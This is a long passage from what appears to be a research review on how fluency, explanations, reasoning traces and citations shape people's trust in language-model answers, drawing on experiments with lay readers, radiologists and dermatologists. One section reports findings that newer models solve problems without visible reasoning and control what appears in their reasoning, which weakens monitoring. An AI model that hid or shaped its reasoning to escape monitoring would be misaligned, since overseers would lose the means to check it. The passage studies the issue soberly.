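Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily the mind takes something in, and the usual claim is that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu apply the idea to generative AI in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review for Microsoft. They write that checking a long output is tiring, so users often take its fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) also reports that people find fluent,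 well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they are accurate. Both works pass on earlier findings without effect sizes, and the psychology that Passi and colleagues cite dates from 2010, long before these systems existed. They are therefore better evidence of what researchers in the field believe than of the size of the effect.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers. One paper was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson chose one abstract at random and added a sentence to the end of it from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence contained a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation whose symbols matched nothing in the abstract. Participants rated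 the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100.

The abstract with the meaningless equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, a small effect (about 0.22 of a standard deviation) that depended heavily on the reader's training. People with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and those in the "other" group, which included education, rated it 13.9 points higher. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The 16 participants with medical degrees rated it 3.0 points higher, but they are far too few to tell whether physicians share the bias. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100, so experience reading research did not protect against it.

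The altered abstract was also one sentence longer, and no group saw a meaningless sentence without an equation, so length may account for some of the gain. Technically trained readers did not rate the altered abstract higher, which suggests that the mathematics mattered, though Eriksson concedes that those readers may differ from the rest in ways other than mathematical training. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest support is an earlier experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, which Eriksson describes. In that experiment, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

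If code impresses readers the way equations do, a physician who cannot read Python is in the same position as the historian looking at the formula, while a programmer is better able to judge the code. This suggests that the people most impressed by code will be those least able to check it, although that is an inference from abstracts to programs.

### Feeling that one understands

A reader may also overestimate how well she understands what she has read. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for four of them, answered a question that required knowing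 the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

People rated their understanding of the mechanisms higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later researchers have found this illusion of understanding in children and in both novice and expert adults, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the effect of nonsense mathematics.

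There is some dispute about what the fall in the ratings means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does or how to operate it with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works, for example, usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone. If so, the first rating partly reflects how well people think they know what the device does or how to use it.

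Either way, the finding matters for code. The physician knows what the stroke-risk program is for, and she can read in the comments what each step is meant to do. She could easily mistake this for knowing what each step does. If she were asked to explain how the program decides that a diagnosis is current, she might realize that she understands less than she thought, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did when they wrote out how a zipper works.

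Their participants began with things they already knew about, whereas a user of a language model receives an explanation from outside. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that people are especially prone to the illusion when they receive an explanation, because they assume that if they can follow the observable part of a phenomenon, they understand the mechanism behind it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes explanations easier to get. This is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

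### Longer explanations, more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models' explanations affect people's judgments, with 301 participants. In the first experiment, each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Few participants knew the academic subjects, and those given trivia questions were instructed not to look up the answers, so they had to rely mostly on the explanation.

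The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer and which users do not normally see. For each, they measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance would give 50%. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence and 59% to 60% for the participants' estimates. The models' internal confidence therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader.

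Participants also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. This finding is less informative, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% of them right. Someone who relied on a model's usual accuracy would therefore have guessed too high. But the choice of questions does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

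In a second experiment, the researchers had the model write nine versions of each answer, combining three degrees of expressed certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the versions without an explanation gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the explanations didn't make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On a measure where guessing would score 50%, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

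The same answers appeared at all three lengths, so length was no evidence of whether an answer was right, yet longer explanations raised readers' confidence. This is the most direct support for the claim that readers respond to form when they should not. It does not show that they respond to it as much as they would with a human author, because no group read explanations written by people. The models are also old, but the result concerns how people read, which changes more slowly than models.

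Visible reasoning and citations have similar effects. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that people accepted more of a model's answers when its reasoning appeared beside them. Participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, although a citation can be a partly valid sign of quality.

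Participants in the second experiment also paid attention to expressions of certainty, which can be informative if they match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the two matched, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the model had assigned its answer a low probability. Participants' confidence then followed the models' accuracy more closely, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

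However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who don't have a better one. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

### When structure makes checking cheaper

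Besides impressing people, structure can help them find mistakes. A worked calculation shows which line to check, and a form puts the patient's age where the physician expects it. If structure makes errors easier to find, it could reduce over-reliance even while it raises confidence in correct answers.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice rather than a fixed human weakness. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will skip both and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

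In five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

- On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. The researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, a grid of 50 by 50, it reduced over-reliance.
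- When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.
- When a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, people over-relied less.

The highlighted path and the written directions contained the same information, but only the highlighted path, which people could check at a glance, helped. This comparison is the most useful one for judging language models, because a fluent paragraph of justification is probably closer to the written directions.

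Explanations had an advantage in the maze task because the path to a wrong exit had to cross a wall, so every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may have no visible flaw. For example, the faulty kidney program looks the same as the correct one to anyone who does not know the constant.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters much less. For example, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted words in a film review can't confirm that the review is favourable, because the AI may have picked out the praise and missed the verdict at the end.

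Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In five cases the explanation let the person check the AI's answer, and the team did better in all five. In the other 24 it did not, and the team did better in only three. In those three, the team also did better without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, which makes it easier to find a rule that fits. The five successes also include the maze experiment.

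Users do not reliably prefer the structures that help them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), the 50 participants preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a series of subproblems, but plainer step-by-step text was better for finding errors.

### When code is cheap to check

Code can help in the way the highlighted path did only if the reader knows enough to recognise a mistake, checking takes less effort than doing the task, and a wrong program looks or behaves differently from a right one.

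Reading the program behind the kidney calculation saves a physician no effort, because she can type the age, sex and creatinine result into a standard calculator faster than she can read the code. A display of the formula's name and the inputs with their dates would be easier to check, because it requires medical knowledge instead of Python.

A query about readmissions is harder to judge. Doing the task by hand could mean reading thousands of records, so checking the query is far less work, at least for someone who knows SQL and the diagnosis codes. Someone who doesn't could check whether a sample of the returned patients belong there, but that would not reveal patients the query wrongly left out. Fok and Weld describe a similar limit with mazes. A drawn path can prove that an exit is reachable, but to know which exit is nearest, the reader also needs to see the paths to the others.

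Running code can be an easier way to check it than reading it. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built an editor that shows the values a program computes beside each line as the user edits. They gave 17 programmers, most of them students, two tasks with five AI-written solutions to each. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, with ties going to the alphabetically first pair, and none of the five solutions was correct. The other was to compute statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five were correct. Eight participants had the live display, and nine had to run the code themselves.

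All six failures to judge the code properly were in the group without the display. On the letter task, three people submitted a wrong program without noticing. On the table task, three ran out of time before working out which solutions were right, which the researchers count as under-reliance. On each task separately, a difference of three failures to none could easily be chance (p = 0.206). Across both tasks, five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it. That difference is less likely to be chance (p is about 0.03), but it combines two kinds of failure and was not the researchers' own test. The result is consistent with the idea that people judge code better when checking it takes less effort, but it is only weak evidence for it.

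One of the three people who submitted a wrong program on the letter task said that reading the comments was a key reason they chose it. According to its opening comment, the code resolved ties alphabetically, but it did not. This is the only evidence among these studies that form misled someone about a program. The evidence that form indicates little about correctness comes directly from structured output, as in the schema figures, while the evidence that form raises confidence comes from research abstracts and prose explanations. A direct test would present right and wrong programs, each in a tidy and an untidy version, tell some readers that a person wrote them and others that a model did, and measure how much the tidiness changed each group's confidence.

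## Step-by-step reasoning as a reason to believe an answer

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question. If the hospital's assistant displayed its trace, the physician might read that the patient is 74 and has high blood pressure and diabetes, that these facts add up to a certain score, and that patients with this score have a yearly stroke risk of 4.2%. How much the steps should raise her confidence depends on whether they are correct or merely convincing, and whether the model used them to reach its answer.

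### Plausible, sound and faithful

Displayed reasoning is plausible if the reader finds it convincing, so the same steps may be plausible to a patient but not to a cardiologist. The reasoning is sound if its premises are true and each step follows from what came before, and it is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Each property can occur without the other two. By the correct equation, the 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 has a filtration rate of about 53. In three invented cases, a model displays some working for this patient:

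| The reasoning is only | What the physician reads | How the model got the number |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A neat calculation with the constant for women, which gives 39 | It copied 39 from an old note |
| Sound | A correct calculation in logarithms, which gives 53 but looks like a mistake to her | It copied 53 from the laboratory report |
| Faithful | "He is 60, so his filtration rate is 60" | Exactly as stated |

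The physician deciding whether to use this one number needs the reasoning to be sound. If the premises are true and the steps follow, the conclusion is right, however the model produced it. Faithfulness matters more for the next patient. A model that copies the laboratory's figure will have nothing to copy when the laboratory has not reported one, and the physician cannot tell from a correct derivation that the number was copied.

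Plausibility is the only one of the three that she can judge just by reading. To judge soundness, she has to check the steps against the record and the formula. Judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as changing something in the record and seeing whether the answer changes while the stated reasons stay the same.

### Whether the displayed steps produced the answer

Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached right answers after writing intermediate text, called a trace, that meant nothing to a reader, and others in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the trace itself, only what appears to be a summary of it. The summary a physician reads may therefore not reflect the trace, which itself may not reflect what the model did.

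Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

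One of these changes is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI measured this by having models answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems estimated to take six minutes.

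Other researchers get a similar result with a wider range of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a person typically needs for a task that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's figure between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

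A physician can calculate a stroke risk in a few minutes, so a model like Astra could probably do it without writing out any steps. If it displays steps anyway, they may have produced the 4.2%, or they may only accompany an answer it had already reached. The AISI result doesn't show which, because a model that can manage without written steps may still use them when it writes them. Models may also be getting better at controlling what they display. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote of AISI's tests that Astra "has greater control over what appears in that reasoning", according to The Stack, a technology news site.

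An observer can still learn a good deal from written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier paper by OpenAI researchers, found that longer traces generally made it easier to tell what a model was doing, and that a weaker model monitored a stronger one better when it could read the stronger one's trace. Catching misbehaviour is a different task from judging whether an answer is right, but both depend on the text containing real information about the model. The evidence so far suggests that it often does, though less dependably in the newest models.

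### Explanations that defend a given answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect readers who don't already know the answer. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model named Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers included an explanation, some included links to sources, some included both and some neither.

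When responses had no links, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Including responses with links brings the two increases closer together, to about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones. Explanations therefore made people more willing to agree with Theta but hardly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

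Explanations also made participants less likely to write follow-up questions. When Theta gave a right answer with no explanation or links, participants wrote a follow-up question 71.4% of the time, compared with 28.2% when it gave an explanation. For wrong answers, the rate fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

When neither had an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues used only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Theta's wrong answers were therefore the ones participants already found likely. This makes the rates of agreement a poor guide to everyday use, but the comparison between answers with and without explanations is still fair.

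Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of South Americans in Brazil. In another, it answered that skin contains more water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation.

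A visible contradiction seems to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation but done little more, since seven in ten people still accepted an answer that the figures in its explanation showed to be wrong. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people questioned ChatGPT freely and then repeated the same tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. They submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

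### Flaws that readers notice and flaws they miss

Anyone who compared two numbers could easily spot Theta's contradictions, but other flaws are harder to see. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read one piece of step-by-step reasoning about an image and a short text that described a social situation. The reasoning ended with a verdict that the behaviour was morally acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and put one kind of error into the rest. Participants reported whether they saw a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

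| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60% of omissions. This makes sense, because to notice an omission the reader has to think of what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is on the page. In the physician's case, the trace lists the patient's age, high blood pressure and diabetes. If the record also mentions an earlier stroke, which adds to the score, the 4.2% is too low even though every sentence in the trace is true. To catch the error, she would have to know that an earlier stroke counts and check the record for one.

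Omissions may also be the most common flaw in practice. When Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models, they found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of it. That estimate is less secure than the human results because they used GPT-5.2 to find the flaws, and models in their tests were much worse at detecting omissions than other errors. In one test, a model found between 31% and 90% of omissions, depending on which of three wordings of the instructions it was given. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of GPT-5.2's judgments, but readers may also consider some omitted steps too obvious to need stating.

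The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and phrases like "without doubt" in the confident one. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages are so low that they must include cases where the reasoning was intact and any reported error was a false alarm. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because a confident tone makes people less willing to report errors, whether or not the reasoning contains any.

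When participants missed an error, their agreement (4.08) and trust (3.12) were close to the levels for intact reasoning. When they reported it, both were lower (3.30 and 1.99). Finding an error may lower trust, but people who already disagree with a verdict may also look harder for errors, and this comparison can't separate the two. On moral questions, agreeing with a verdict despite a bad argument for it isn't necessarily a mistake, because the reader may have better reasons to agree. These results are better evidence about which flaws people notice than about over-reliance.

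### The false-trust experiment

Palod and colleagues used physics, chemistry and mathematics problems with definite answers, taken from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school and could follow an explanation but would mostly be unable to solve the problems themselves. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. Every participant judged eight AI answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

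One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the full trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced the answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth group saw a justification that a different model wrote afterward, when instructed to explain why the answer was correct. The last group saw that other model's arguments for and against the answer.

The researchers define false trust as

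false trust = wrong answers that people judged correct / all answers that people judged correct.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a group accepts 75 right answers and 54 wrong ones, its false trust is 54/129, or 41.9%. Someone who accepted every answer in this experiment would score 50%, because half the answers were wrong. False trust differs from over-reliance because a group can lower its false trust by accepting more right answers, even if it accepts just as many wrong ones as before.

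| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and justifications persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. Their results don't support this for traces. Showing the full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Another of their tables has slightly different figures, with acceptance of correct answers rising from 61% to 76%. Combined with the accuracy in that table, this implies that acceptance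 of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to 55%.

False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and justifications increased it. They attribute the high figure to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is reasonable, but it also means that the explanations helped participants judge the answers.

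The claim better fits the one-sided justification, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 points and of wrong ones by about four. Arguments for and against had the best effect on wrong answers, lowering their acceptance by about seven points. However, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 21.0 points with the trace and 20.8 with both sets of arguments, so the two helped people tell right from wrong answers about equally well, though the trace made people more accepting overall.

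These results rest on about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones in each group, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent suggests that chance alone would produce the trace's effect on right answers about 3% of the time, and the seven-point drop with both sets of arguments about 30% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that arguments for and against reduce over-reliance, and it gives no sign that the trace increases it.

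It does offer good evidence that readers confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the justifications and only 56.5% of the full traces. Yet the justifications came from a model that had not produced the answers and was given only the problem and the answer to defend, so they had no connection to how the answers were reached.

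When people found a real trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. But they judged fewer answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, 55.8% compared with 66.7%. A confusing trace may be a useful warning, because a model may write a messier trace when it has difficulty solving a problem.

### Radiologists with and without the reasoning

A trial with physicians seems to contradict the more pessimistic view of explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes how 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked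 without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. They also measured how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's:

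| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first entry, 80% for all five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct, and the figures for the list refer to its first entry. Radiologists matched about three in ten wrong diagnoses whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or a single diagnosis. The reasoning looks like strong protection against wrong advice only when compared with the list, so it is more accurate to say that the list did harm than that the reasoning prevented it.

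Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five gives a false impression of completeness, so physicians stop thinking of other possibilities. They cite older research on how people judge whether a diagram of possible faults is complete. This false impression could also explain why the list had the opposite effect to Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against an answer, although both present more than one view. Unlike the arguments, which included reasons to doubt the answer, the list gave a reason to believe each of its entries.

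The model's accuracy differed between formats, which complicates every comparison. Of the 20 cases, it was wrong on four when it wrote out its reasoning and five when it gave a single diagnosis, while the first entry on the list was wrong on seven. Since radiologists accepted about nine in ten right diagnoses, the one extra case the model got right with reasoning could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points between the reasoning and single-diagnosis groups. The wrong diagnoses also differed between formats, and some may have been especially tempting. As with the breast-imaging trainees, a match between the radiologist's diagnosis and the model's does not show that the radiologist followed the advice.

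Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still had an advantage. But when they kept only the cases where the AI's correctness was the same in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this excludes the cases where advice made the biggest difference. The percentages suggest that only eight of the 20 cases remained.

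The radiologists also may not have been checking the steps. When the model's diagnosis was right, they matched it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning contained an error. If they had relied on the steps to judge the diagnosis, they should have matched it less often when the steps were faulty. More likely, they formed a view from the scan and accepted diagnoses that agreed with it.

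### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. The 12.2 points in the radiology trial are the difference between having a diagnosis with reasoning and having no AI, so they include the effect of the diagnosis itself. Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues instead compared answers with and without explanations. On that comparison, the radiology trial agrees with the false-trust experiment. In both, showing the model's reasoning barely changed how often participants accepted wrong answers.

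How an explanation was produced may also matter. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't, and Palod and colleagues used a similar instruction to produce their one-sided justifications. Both raised acceptance of wrong answers, though the one-sided justifications did so only slightly. The traces and the radiology reasoning, which came from a model still working towards an answer, did not raise it. A model that works through a problem may leave signs of difficulty, such as a false start or a step that doesn't quite follow, while an instruction to defend a conclusion doesn't call for any. That would explain the different effects, but the pattern comes from three quite different studies, and nobody has tested it directly.

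Expertise affects how often people reject wrong answers. Radiologists accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came alone or with reasoning, while Palod and colleagues' high school graduates accepted about half of the wrong answers. It is less clear that experts benefit more from the reasoning. In cases within each radiologist's own specialty, Spitzer and colleagues found that the reasoning group was 13.0 points more accurate than the group without AI, and the single-diagnosis group was 7.9 points more accurate. The advantage of reasoning over a single diagnosis was no greater in these cases than in the trial as a whole.

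In the false-trust experiment, the trace seemed to help people who knew less. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem correctly judged 46.7% of answers shown without a trace and 58.9% of those shown with one. Those who said they knew the solution did better without the trace (80.0% against 63.6%). These subgroups are small, but the second result would make sense if people who can solve a problem need little explanation and may be misled by it.

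As with the mazes, an explanation helps when it is easy to check, which depends on both the flaw and the reader. Almost anyone can easily spot a contradiction between two numbers, but a diagnosis missing from the stroke-risk trace is easy to spot only for someone who knows which diagnoses belong in the score.

The best format depends on how often the model is wrong. In the false-trust experiment, half the answers were wrong. For every 1,000 answers, replacing the trace with arguments for and against would lead people to accept about 36 fewer wrong answers and reject about 37 more right ones. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted its answers at the same rates, they would accept only seven fewer wrong answers and reject 66 more right ones. People would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be that reliable, so these numbers are only illustrative. Even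 with that tradeoff, a physician might prefer the arguments if rejecting a correct 4.2% means a few minutes with a calculator and accepting a wrong one leaves a patient without treatment.

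## Citations and visible tool use

A reasoning trace is entirely generated text, so it gives a physician nothing outside the model to compare it with. Some systems also show sources or tool results. The hospital's assistant might print the 4.2% with a numbered link to a treatment guideline, or show that it sent the patient's details to a stroke-risk calculator and got a number back. Tying an answer to something outside the model is called grounding. How much this should reassure the physician depends on how the source or result got into the answer.

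### How sources and tool results reach an answer

CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease, shows how retrieval works. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built it to study how physicians use cited answers. For the questions they put to physicians, it worked like this:

1. The researchers cut clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook into passages. Software stored each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects had similar numbers.
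2. A language model planned a search for the question, and the software fetched the 50 closest passages.
3. The same model judged whether those passages contained enough to answer the question. If not, it rewrote the search and tried again, for at most three rounds.
4. A ranking program picked the ten best passages, numbered them and placed them in front of the question.
5. A second language model answered, with instructions to use only those passages and to list the numbers of the ones it used.

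This design ensures that the cited passages exist, but not that they support the answer, because the model generates the list of numbers in step 5 and no later step compares passage 3 with the conclusion.

Other systems attach sources differently. In the experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, ChatGPT answered first, and the researchers then entered its answer into a search engine and attached the top results. A source found this way may confirm the answer, but the answer was not based on it. A model with no search tool can also write a citation from memory, and that source may not exist. All of these citations can look the same on screen.

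When a model calls a calculator with a patient's details, separate software runs the calculation and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. The calculator may contain an error, like the wrong constant in the kidney program, but the model's final answer can be wrong even when the calculator is correct. The examples in the table are invented.

| What fails | Example with the stroke risk | How the physician could find out |
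|---|---|---|
| The search finds the wrong source | The guideline is an old edition | Look at its date |
| The model misreads the right source | It takes the risk from the row for the next score up | Read the row |
| A correct tool gets wrong inputs | The calculator counts an old diagnosis as current | Compare the inputs with the record |
| The model ignores the result | The calculator returns 2.8%, but the answer gives 4.2% | Compare the result with the answer |

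### Physicians with cited answers

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians who worked in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether the answer seemed right, and could then change their own answer. In this part of the study, CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital could run on its own computers.

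Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Everyone answered each question twice, but the second look seems to account for little of the gain. All 110 corrections came on questions where CORA was right, and in the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, nobody reached the right answer. The study can't show how much the citations contributed, because no group saw CORA's answers without them.

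The same counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions. A physician who copied it every time would have been about five percentage points more accurate than the group.

Citations helped distinguish CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the 154 questions where most of them thought at least one passage supported the answer, compared with 65.8% of the other 38. Apparent support nearly doubled the odds of a right answer (a likelihood ratio of about 1.9), and its absence cut the odds to roughly a quarter of their original value. Schema validity had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04.

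Some of that may reflect the physicians' own knowledge. They had answered the question and seen CORA's answer before they rated the passages, and a physician who agrees with an answer may be more likely to see support for it. The percentages imply that CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong, and that on 11 of those most raters still saw a supporting citation.

The effect on reliance was large. The table gives RAIR and RSR separately for decisions with and without apparent support.

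| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The two RSR figures are based on 25 and 23 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its cause is uncertain.

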